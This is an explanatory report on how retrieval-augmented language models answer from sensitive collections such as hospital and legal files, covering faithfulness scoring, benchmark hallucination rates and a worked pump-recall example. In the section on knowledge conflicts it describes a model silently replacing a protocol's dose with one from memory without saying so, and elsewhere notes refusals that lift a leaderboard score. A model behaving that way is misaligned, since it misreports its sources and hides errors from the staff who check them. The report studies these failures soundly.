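# Faithfulness and Verifiability of Answers Generated from Sensitive Document Collections

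## How language models answer from a private document collection

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions from documents it was not trained on. A search program first finds short passages in a document collection that seem relevant to the question. The model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system that answered general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia. Organisations now use the method on patient files, legal case files and company email.

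Organisations have practical reasons to let a model search their documents instead of training it on them. A model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends and never included a client's files, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. An organisation could train the model further on its own documents, but this requires access to the model's weights, which many commercial suppliers withhold, and it degrades abilities the model already had. Confidentiality is another reason, which Germany's federal and state data protection authorities set out in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). An organisation can delete an entry from a searchable store and decide which employees may see it, but deleting something a model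 learned in training remains an unsolved problem, and nobody can set access rights to it user by user.

### Cutting and indexing the documents

Before anyone asks a question, a program converts every document into plain text and cuts it into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For office files, the Datenschutzkonferenz advises stripping out page numbers, headers and footers first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping headings, dates and authorship as metadata, and letting neighbouring passages overlap a little so that context is not lost at the cuts.

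Where a document is split matters a good deal. Splitting it after a fixed number of words takes little computation, but it can separate a rule from its exception, and the search may then find one without the other. Some newer systems use a language model to look for natural breaks instead. With either method, Tang and colleagues observe, the designer has to decide how to split the documents before the first question arrives, and cannot yet know whether the decision was right.

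A second, specialised model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A memo about withdrawing a pump from use and a notice about a device recall may share few words, but their embeddings should be similar. According to BayLfD's *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide from Bavaria's data protection commissioner, embeddings made from personal data usually count as personal data themselves, because a similarity search allows conclusions about the underlying text. This is so even though people cannot read the numbers or explain why a passage received them.

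The index is the searchable store of all passages and their embeddings. Many indexes also support keyword search, which misses paraphrases but is often safer for names and identifiers, such as a pump's serial number. When Lewis and colleagues compared the two approaches in their own system, it gave exactly correct answers to 44.0% of general-knowledge questions with embedding search and 31.8% with keyword search. Keyword search did slightly better when the task was to check statements full of proper names.

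An index also has to be updated as documents are added or changed. Microsoft indexes the files and mailboxes of companies that use its Copilot assistant. It adds new documents on shared sites once a day and updates already indexed documents as soon as they change. Superseded documents are harder to handle because an old draft stays in the index until someone removes it. The draft's embedding may be as close to a question as the final version's, since closeness reflects similarity of meaning and not whether a document is still valid.

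### From the question to a cited answer

When a question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it with the same model and looks for the nearest passages. In the design of Lewis and colleagues, the probability that the search assigns to a passage *z*, given a question *x*, is

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the embedding of the passage and q(x) that of the question. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, which gives a large result when the lists point in the same direction. The system keeps only the top few passages; Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training.

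Deployed systems usually do more at this stage. They may rewrite the question to resemble the documents more closely, or reorder the candidates with a slower, more accurate program. If the documents are confidential, a permission filter excludes passages the user is not allowed to read. Microsoft's assistant, for instance, draws only on content the user could already open.

Next the system builds the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It contains the question, the retrieved passages and instructions, for example to answer only from the sources supplied. The retrieved passages are called the context. The system assembles a new context for every question, and the model itself does not change.

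The model then writes the answer, and many systems instruct it to give a citation for each claim, a claim being one self-contained statement that a reader could check by itself. What such a citation is worth depends partly on how the passages entered the model. In the 2020 design, the model in effect worked out its answer *y* separately for each passage, and the system added up the results, weighted by how well each passage matched the question:

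p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In one variant of the system, Lewis and colleagues could compute how much each passage counted towards each word of the answer. Most systems no longer work this way. As Tang and colleagues describe it, they paste all the passages into one prompt by default, and this produces no such weights. The model generates the citation as text, in the same way as the rest of the answer, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it points to the right passage.

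### Parametric memory

A model can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the context. Lewis and colleagues called a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, its parametric memory. Here the term means whatever the model knows from training and not from the context. When their system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, it weighted some retrieved passages more heavily than others at the first word of each book title, then weighted them more evenly for the rest of the title. The model still completed "The Sun Also Rises" when the researchers removed the search.

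Lewis and colleagues tested how much a system's answers depend on its document index rather than the model's parametric memory, using 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 ones with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 office-holders and 4% for the 2018 ones. The answers therefore depended mostly on the index, which is what an organisation wants if it expects correcting a file to change the answers its staff read. But on one set of general-knowledge questions, the system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and the rest must have come from parametric memory.

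Answering from parametric memory is useful in a trivia system but a problem in a hospital, because a statement from memory has no source in the hospital's files and can look exactly like one that does. The German authorities Datenschutzkonferenz and BayLfD describe an ideal in which all facts come from the documents and the model contributes only the language, but both concede that the technology does not reliably achieve it. The Datenschutzkonferenz adds that the model may even disregard the documents when they conflict with its training. A system still needs parametric memory, because a model without it could not interpret words such as "pump".

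### Search agents and whole files

The pipeline described so far searches only once, so it cannot try again if a badly worded question returns the wrong documents. A search agent is a language model that decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by whether the model controls the sequence of steps, so a system that searches five times on a schedule its designer fixed is still a pipeline.

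Some agents search the raw files without an index. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave agents a programmer's text-search commands and no embeddings. On a test of hard multi-step research questions, the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered 80% correctly this way, against 69% with an embedding-based search tool, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The gain came mainly from making better use of the relevant documents the agents found, by searching inside them and checking details, rather than from finding more of them. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, also found that plain text search generally beat embedding search on 116 questions about long conversation histories, though the scores depended strongly on the software around the model. According to *DR-DCI* (2026), text-search commands become slow and unstable as a collection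 grows, so it adds back a search program that pulls promising documents into a smaller workspace. That combination still worked with 10 million documents.

Answers from agents are harder to trace. In the pipeline, the context is one short list of passages that a system can store with the answer. An agent's context grows over many searches and may also shrink. One setting that Li and colleagues tested blanks out older search results once they pass 240,000 characters and keeps only the last dozen turns. When the model writes its answer, text that guided the search may no longer be in its context.

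The other alternative is to skip the search and give the model every document. GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens (word fragments), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* product page lists one million. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), Hamilton, Singh and colleagues asked two small models 162 questions about three industrial machines. With all three manuals in the context, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% when the system retrieved passages by meaning, but supplying the full manuals used 26 times as many tokens per question. Three manuals are a tiny collection, however, and adding more text can lower accuracy. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy across 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though several of those models, such as Llama 3.3 70B,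 are well behind the current best.

One patient's record often fits in a language model's context, though a hospital's whole archive does not. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a tool at Stanford's hospital system that loads a patient's record into the context and splits it into parts if it is too long. The clinician chooses the kinds of data and the period to load, doing some of the selection that a search program would otherwise do. In the first three months after launch, staff used ChatEHR in 23,000 sessions, most commonly to request summaries. Summaries still need checking even when the whole record is loaded, because by the developers' estimate the average one contained 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it.

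### What makes a collection sensitive

Documents can be sensitive for several reasons, and who needs protection depends on the reason. One reason is that they contain personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to some personal data, including data about health (Article 9) and criminal convictions (Article 10). Ordinary personal data appears almost everywhere. For example, the Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD) reminds public bodies that Word and PDF files regularly contain their authors' names in hidden fields, whatever the text is about.

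Legal privilege lets a client keep exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice from opponents and courts, but a client who shares them too freely can lose that protection. Trade secret protection can be lost in a similar way. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information counts as a trade secret only if it is not generally known in its field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company whose assistant shows a document containing trade secrets to all staff may therefore weaken its legal position. For state secrets in the United States, Executive Order 13526 set three classification levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave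 damage for Top Secret.

Sensitive documents need not be kept out of every answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "protected knowledge" for content that may support an answer as long as the system discloses no more of it than a policy allows. Several parties have a stake in where that limit lies. The asker needs an answer to act on and a way to check it. The document owner wants people to use the files without exposing them. The person described in a file has an interest in both secrecy and accuracy, and may not know that the system exists. An auditor later has to establish what the system answered, to whom, and on what basis. These interests can conflict. For example, showing the asker the full source makes an answer easy to check, but may also reveal a patient's name.

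### A hospital example

An invented case brings these interests together. A hospital has recalled a pump, and its index contains four passages that bear on the recall.

| Passage | Content | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The hospital must tell wards of a device recall within 24 hours of the manufacturer's warning. | All staff |
| P2 | The pump recall notice went out on 4 March. | All staff |
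| P3 | The manufacturer warned the hospital on 27 February, and a named patient came to harm on 2 March. | Investigators only |
| P4 | The notice went out on 1 March. (An outdated draft, still in the index.) | All staff |

A nurse who has no access to P3 asks whether the hospital handled the recall on time. The answer that comes back makes five claims:

- (a) Wards must hear of a device recall within 24 hours of the manufacturer's warning, citing P1.
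- (b) The recall notice went out on 4 March, citing P2.
- (c) The manufacturer's warning came on 27 February, citing P2.
- (d) The pump is the most common in Europe, with no citation.
- (e) The notice was therefore late.

Each of these claims raises a different problem.

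## What it means for an answer to be faithful to its sources

An answer is faithful when the context supports every claim in it. Only the retrieved passages count as evidence, so a claim is not faithful merely because it is true, appears elsewhere in the collection, or matches the model's parametric memory. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this strict definition because it lets an auditor verify every claim by reading only the retrieved documents. The word has a second meaning in research on how models work internally, which becomes important for citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains that, in this sense, a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Here faithfulness refers only to the relation between an answer and its context, regardless of how the model produced the answer.

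The usual score is a fraction:

faithfulness = (claims the context supports) / (all claims in the answer)

To compute a faithfulness score, a person or a program splits the answer into claims, checks each one against the context, and divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. RAGAS, an evaluation tool for RAG systems, works this way, and *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes the same calculation for legal work.

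Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2025), counts a whole answer as inaccurate if it contains a single ungrounded claim. An answer with nineteen supported claims and one invented one would fail this test, but would score 0.95 if measured by the fraction of its claims that are supported. The fraction also gives every claim the same weight, so padding raises it. If two of an answer's five claims are supported, adding five sentences copied from the context raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 without removing any of the three unsupported claims.

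### Supported, contradicted, baseless

A claim is supported if the context implies it, contradicted if the context conflicts with it, and baseless if the context does neither. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a company's rules for a free trial, which lasts 14 days and is open only to new users. "The free trial lasts 14 days" is supported, "the policy applies to all users" is contradicted, and a statement that the trial includes priority email support is baseless, because the rules don't cover email support.

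Contradicted and baseless claims both count against an answer. A checker can show that a claim is contradicted by pointing to one sentence in the context, but has to read the whole context to be sure that nothing supports a baseless claim.

Older work divides hallucinations, or content that a model makes up, into intrinsic and extrinsic. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) introduced these terms in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information from the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that a reader could not infer from it. Later authors often use "intrinsic" to mean contradicted and "extrinsic" to mean baseless. For instance, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic as inconsistent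 with the context and extrinsic as unverifiable from it.

The 2020 categories do not match the three verdicts exactly. One of the 2020 examples of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The summary recombined words from the article, but the article did not establish whether Khan had held the office, so the claim would be judged baseless.

### Scoring the hospital's answer

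The verdicts on the five claims about the pump recall depend on whether the context includes P3, the restricted passage with the date of the manufacturer's warning. The table omits P4, the old draft, for now.

| Claim | With P3 in the context | Without P3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wards must hear within 24 hours of the warning | Supported (P1) | Supported (P1) |
| (b) The notice went out on 4 March | Supported (P2) | Supported (P2) |
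| (c) The warning came on 27 February | Supported (P3) | Baseless |
| (d) The pump is the most common in Europe | Baseless | Baseless |
| (e) The notice was late | Supported (P1, P2 and P3 together) | Baseless |
| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The answer has the same wording in both columns, but it scores 0.8 for an investigator, whose context may include P3, and 0.4 for the nurse. The warning did come on 27 February, but nothing in the nurse's context supports that statement.

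Claim (c) cites P2, which does not mention the warning. This error does not change the faithfulness verdict, which depends on whether anything in the context supports the claim. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues likewise told their annotators to ignore wrong reference numbers. Citation accuracy needs a separate check.

### Truth, relevance and completeness

A faithful answer can be false. If the search had returned P4 and missed P2, the model could have written that the notice went out on 1 March, and P4, an outdated draft, would have fully supported the claim. The annotation rules of Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues explicitly label a claim "Supported" if it matches the article, even when it is clearly wrong. A claim can also be true but baseless, like claim (c) in the nurse's answer. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't measure the quality of the documents, and a perfectly faithful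 assistant can misinform hospital staff if the archive is badly kept.

A faithful answer is not necessarily useful. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report fully supports this answer. Because a model could score well by being vague, the FACTS test first disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request, then counts the grounded answers among the rest. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) presents a second version of the test, with the same prompts and updated judge models.

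The formula does not measure completeness, because it counts only the claims that an answer makes. An answer consisting only of claim (a) would score 1.0 but teach the nurse nothing about the recall. Omissions can also mislead, for example when an answer gives one date and does not mention that another document gives a different one.

A faithfulness score can rise when the documents are removed. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 250 biomedical questions using five search methods, and then again with no retrieved passages. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it. The evaluation tool, DeepEval, counted claims as faithful unless they contradicted the context, and an empty context contains nothing for a claim to contradict. Bal and Puhan call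 the higher score an artefact. Their score for how well the answers addressed the questions fell from at least 0.658 with retrieval to 0.287 without it.

The same rule would give the nurse's answer a perfect 1.0, because none of the five claims contradicts P1 or P2. Counting supported claims gives 0.4, or zero if the context is empty. Tools can use the name "faithfulness" for either measure, so a buyer comparing products needs to know how each tool treats baseless claims. Bal and Puhan describe the metric in terms of support, although the tool measured the absence of contradiction.

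### Hard cases

**A conclusion from several passages.** Claim (e), that the notice was late, follows only from P1, P2 and P3 together. Most definitions count such a claim as faithful. Maynez and colleagues do not call content a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues also allow arithmetic and paraphrase. But the context must contain every link in the inference. If P1 applied only to implanted devices, claim (e) would also need a passage showing that the pump is one. People have to judge which inferences are reasonable, and the formula does not help them do so.

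**Conflicting documents.** Once P4 is in the context, one passage supports claim (b) and another contradicts it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues told annotators to weigh the source, its date and its authority first, and to choose "Contradicted" if several labels still seemed equally fitting. The verdict can therefore depend on whether P4 still includes the word "draft". If it does, an annotator can discount P4, and (b) stays supported. If the program that split the documents dropped the heading, (b) becomes contradicted, and the scores in the table fall to 0.6 and 0.2. A claim that the notice went out on 1 March would be contradicted in the same way. The model could avoid the problem by reporting that one document gives 4 March and another 1 March, which the context fully supports. Claim (e) is supported in either case when P3 is present, because both dates fall after the 28 February deadline.

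An answer can be unfaithful because it drops a qualifier from its source. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models short reference texts and three-part questions. Even when told to use only the texts, the models sometimes overstated them. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Mohammadi counts this as an unsupported claim, and under the three verdicts it is baseless, because the text doesn't say what the other programmes require. In the hospital, a model might shorten P1 to "wards must hear of a recall within 24 hours" and leave out that the 24 hours start with the manufacturer's warning. A reader could then count from the hospital's own decision and conclude that a late notice was on time. These errors are hard to judge, and Mohammadi reports flagging some close paraphrases as errors and reversing the decision on a second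 reading.

**Common knowledge.** Claim (d) might well be true, but under Mohammadi's rule an added claim counts against the answer even if it is true. Other definitions are less strict. FACTS exempts claims that do not require grounding. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. They mark an answer down for calling Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar when the article gives only his surname. Under their rule, a nurse's assistant could probably explain what an infusion pump is, but a claim about the pump's share of the European market would be baseless.

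Suppose the model had refused to answer, telling the nurse only that the documents do not show when the warning came. That response contains no claim about the recall that a checker could look up, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A program that treats the sentence as a claim anyway will find no passage that states it and mark it unsupported. Mohammadi ran into this with RAGAS, which scored all twenty responses in a hand-labelled sample below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged to contain no unsupported claims. Among other things, the tool had counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues avoid this by recording separately that the model gave no answer. Someone still has to decide whether the model was right to refuse, which depends on what the passages contained.

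### When the passages do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a context contains enough information to answer a question. The context is sufficient if and only if there is some answer that is plausible given the information in it. The answer must be of the right kind (a place, if the question asks for a birthplace), and the context must settle the question, but the answer need not be true. Anyone can therefore apply the test before the model has written anything and without knowing the correct answer.

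The answer may be spread over several passages, but the reader must not have to invent the link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. If the context says only that Ali lives in Paris, it does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille would settle it. Contradictory information also makes a context insufficient, but only for questions whose answer depends on the contradiction. With all four passages in the context, P2 and P4 conflict on the date of the notice, so the date can't be determined, but they still show that the notice was late.

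The nurse's context is insufficient without P3, even though every passage in it is about the recall. A search program does not warn of this. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) observe in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by meaning always returns its closest passages, even when the index does not contain the answer. They describe contexts that, like the nurse's, cover only part of what the question needs, and others that are on topic but contain no answer. The necessary facts may also be spread across passages that are insufficient alone but sufficient together, which a checker who reads each passage separately would miss.

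Under strict faithfulness, a model with insufficient context should abstain (decline to answer), because any definite answer to a question the passages do not settle is baseless by definition. The model can still report what the passages do establish. *CLADE* (2026) criticises the two-way split into sufficient and insufficient because a passage can narrow an answer down without settling it. In the nurse's case, for example, P1 and P2 show that a notice sent on 4 March was on time only if the warning came on 3 March or later. A good reply would state the rule and the date of the notice, mention the conflicting draft, and say that the available documents do not show when the warning came. Mohammadi's method, which scores each part of a question separately, would give such a reply credit both for answering the parts the documents cover and for withholding the rest.

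A correct answer does not prove that the context was sufficient. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from parametric memory, and others were probably luck, since a guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question. The nurse's question is of this type, so a model that always answers "late" would be right about this recall without any evidence.

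One way to tell whether a correct answer came from the sources or from luck is to ask the same question twice, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. One context contains the key information and the other lacks it, as in the two columns of the hospital table. A faithful model answers correctly with the information and abstains without it. Answering without the information is over-answering, and abstaining despite having it is over-abstention. Both rates need to be measured, because a model that refuses every question would never over-answer. Even a correct answer counts as an error if the context lacks the key information, and Zhang and colleagues call this leakage from the model's internal knowledge.

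### Whether context-only faithfulness is the right standard

Not everyone agrees that a true statement is an error if the source does not contain it. Maynez and colleagues, whose terms the field uses, argued for tolerating additions that are true and improve a summary. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and the BBC journalists whose summaries are in their data often included true information that was not in the article. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also suggests that such additions could lead to better summaries.

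In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train question-answering models towards an openly different standard. If the search fails but the model knows the answer, it should give that answer rather than say "I don't know". It should abstain only when neither the passages nor its memory contains the answer. Joren and colleagues lean the same way. Their ideal model combines the context with what it already knows, and they warn that abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers.

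The strongest practical reason for this view is that documents contain mistakes. If a typing error in a drug protocol multiplied a dose by ten, a strictly faithful assistant would repeat it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests models on passages in which the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. It accepts only abstention as correct, although repeating the wrong answer would be faithful under the strict definition.

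Defenders of the strict standard reply that readers cannot tell which additions are true. Maynez and colleagues' own results support this reply, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong. The study tested summarisers from 2020, so the figure should not be applied to current models, which know far more. But Yu and colleagues' argument does not depend on error rates. Where an organisation's documents are the authoritative record, as with the terms of a subscription plan, what a model learned in training may come from another plan or year, and a reader who checks the documents will not find the claim.

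Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of fact in question. A model may state the normal dose of a common drug more accurately from its training than a mistyped protocol does. But training cannot supply the date a particular hospital sent a notice, and general knowledge cannot show that P4 is out of date. Shin and colleagues test whether a model "knows" something by sampling its answers and comparing them with the correct one, and nobody has the correct answers for a hospital's unexamined files. Relaxing the standard for facts that exist only in the collection therefore gains almost nothing and allows guesses into answers.

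The case for accepting correct claims that are missing from the sources is stronger for general knowledge, and the choice of standard may have to depend on the user's purpose. *When Context Misleads* (2026) judges answers against the supplied context when the user asks the model to follow it, and against the facts when the user wants the truth. A system could also mark which claims in an answer come from the documents and which come from general knowledge. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a study of questions about geography, labels each claim by its source and by whether it is correct. A hospital assistant could report the dose in the protocol and add, marked as general knowledge, that it looks ten times too high. A pharmacist would want to see that warning, but the strict score would count it as an unsupported claim.

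## How often models depart from their sources, and why

For models released in 2025, published rates of unfaithful answers range from about 3% to 70%. The rates vary with the test as much as with the model. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the end of that year, failed 13.6% of the time on one well-known test and 31% on another.

### The main measurements

Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination-detection software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 that ranks models by how often their summaries are unfaithful. It rebuilt the test in November 2025 because the top models had similar scores. The new version has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields that include law, medicine and finance. About half are easy, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half are hard, such as the reference manual for a computer chip. Each model has to summarise each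 article in at most a fifth of its length, and the prompt includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Vectara's own detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, which placed it outside the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason at length before answering, exceeded 10%.

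Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test ranks the models differently. Human contractors wrote requests that need a long answer based on one document, again of up to 32,000 tokens. The December 2025 results in *The FACTS Leaderboard* put Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 74.2% of its answers counted as accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, too close to rank given a margin of about two points on each score. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro leads the overall FACTS table, which averages four tests, mainly because of its scores on web search and on recalling facts without documents.

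A third measurement, FaithJudge, starts from human labels. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) used 75 articles with summaries by ten models, in which people had marked the errors. To grade a new summary, a judge model is given the article along with the other summaries and their marked errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this method reached 84% balanced accuracy against the human labels (the average of the accuracy on good and on bad summaries). The best result without the annotated examples was 68.8%. The FaithJudge leaderboard also covers question answering and short business descriptions written from data. Tamber and colleagues report that twelve models departed from their sources at rates from 6.3% to 20.7%.

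All these figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced the leaders, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's best model will err. But the reasons the three tests disagree still apply to any figure a supplier quotes.

### Why the numbers disagree

| | Vectara | *The FACTS Leaderboard* (grounding) | Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Answer, summarise or rewrite from a document | Summarise, answer questions, describe a business from data |
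| What fails | A summary scoring below 0.5 | An answer with any ungrounded claim, or one that does not address the request | A response with a hallucination, or an invalid one |
| Judge | Vectara's detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, averaged | o3-mini with human-labelled examples |
| Refusals | Left out of the rate | Fail if they do not address the request | Fail if the model does not do the task |

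All three tests pass or fail a whole response, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Suppose each claim in an answer has the same small chance *e* of being unsupported, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims then contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If one claim in a hundred is unsupported, 9.6% of ten-claim answers and 33% of forty-claim answers fail. On this simple model, Gemini 3 Pro's two results are compatible with a single error rate per claim if its FACTS answers contained about two and a half times as many claims as its Vectara summaries. Real errors tend to cluster, and answers can also fail FACTS for vagueness, so the calculation shows only how much of the difference length alone could explain. The hospital's answer about the pump recall would fail under either rule, even for an investigator, because claim (d) has no source.

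Refusals can move a score in either direction. A model that declines to summarise the hardest articles improves its rate at Vectara, so Vectara publishes an answer rate beside it and limits its top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time. The same refusals could lower a model's score on FACTS.

Measured rates also depend on the choice of documents. Tamber and colleagues' 75 articles came from Vectara's older leaderboard and were selected because automatic detectors gave conflicting results on them. Human annotators labelled 396 of 750 summaries of these articles (53%) "unwanted", meaning contradicted or unsupported. That rate is far above the leaderboard's usual rates and reflects the selection more than the models. Annotators labelled another 84 summaries "benign" because the added material was true but missing from the article. Those 84 also fail under the strict definition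 of faithfulness, but FaithJudge passed 50 of them.

Then there is the judge. Tamber and colleagues compared how the two leaderboards ranked the ten models with how human annotators ranked them. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the wrong order and Vectara's older leaderboard sixteen. (Detectors have errors of their own, which a later section covers.)

A buyer should also know that some of the companies running these tests have a stake in the results. Vectara sells the detector that produces its rates, and high rates are good for that business. The post announcing its new leaderboard ends with an offer of the detector to companies that want fewer hallucinations. This does not make the figures wrong, and several of Tamber's co-authors worked at Vectara when they published the weaknesses of its open detector. Google tests its own models with one of its own models as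 a judge. It added GPT-5 as a second judge because models tend to score their own output higher.

### Commercial tools for lawyers

Vectara and FACTS give the model the right document, so they measure only the writing, whereas a deployed system also has to find the document. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, is the best-known test of complete systems, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers put 202 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, after both companies had advertised retrieval as a solution to invented law. They registered their plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support what it said.

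LexisNexis's tool and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Retrieval helped, but much less than advertised. Later papers tend to cite the lower figure, which describes the better tools and leaves out Westlaw's higher rate. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites one query in six, and *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites "over 17%".

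None of these is a faithfulness rate in the sense used here. A tool that finds an overruled judgment and reports it accurately is faithful to its context, but the Stanford graders would have marked the answer incorrect. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that this wider standard is right for law, where a cited authority must exist and must support the claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of proceedings. The hospital has the same problem with P4, the outdated draft.

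*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tested models without search. An annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned in written exam answers. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 34.7% of its mentions when given only the question and 30.8% when also given worked examples. Adding legal provisions to the examples lowered the rate for every model tested. The hallucination rate was 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for statutes. These percentages count individual mentions, so they are not comparable with Stanford's, which count whole answers.

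### When memory overrides the context

Training gives models no particular tendency to follow a source document. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, which, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, encourages plausible text in general but does not directly optimise for factual accuracy. When a retrieved passage conflicts with what a model learned in training, the answer may follow either one.

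To study knowledge conflicts, researchers give models texts that contradict what they learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. The models answered first from memory and then with a text in which the correct answer had been altered, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. Models that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer in the text more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to switch when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more likely to switch when they had been unsure of their first answer.

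This predicts two different behaviours in a hospital. Given the mistyped drug protocol described earlier, the model may replace the tenfold dose with the one it learned in training, without saying so. The replacement may be medically right, but the answer no longer reports what the protocol says, and the pharmacist who should fix the protocol never hears about the error. The model has not learned the date of a recall notice, so it will probably repeat whatever the passage says, including P4's wrong date.

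There is also evidence from inside the models. In current language models, attention heads carry information forward from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, and feed-forward layers add information stored during training. In *ReDeEP* (2024), Sun, Zang and colleagues measured both contributions while small Llama models wrote answers from documents. A context score measured how closely the output followed the parts of the context that the attention heads had selected, and a memory score measured how much the feed-forward layers changed the model's prediction of the next word. Hallucinated text tended to have a low context score and a high memory score.

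Sun and colleagues then strengthened the attention heads that copy from the context and weakened the feed-forward layers that add knowledge memorized in training, and the models hallucinated less. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. However, the models tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't repeat the measurement on commercial models whose suppliers keep the internals secret.

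### Long and distracting context

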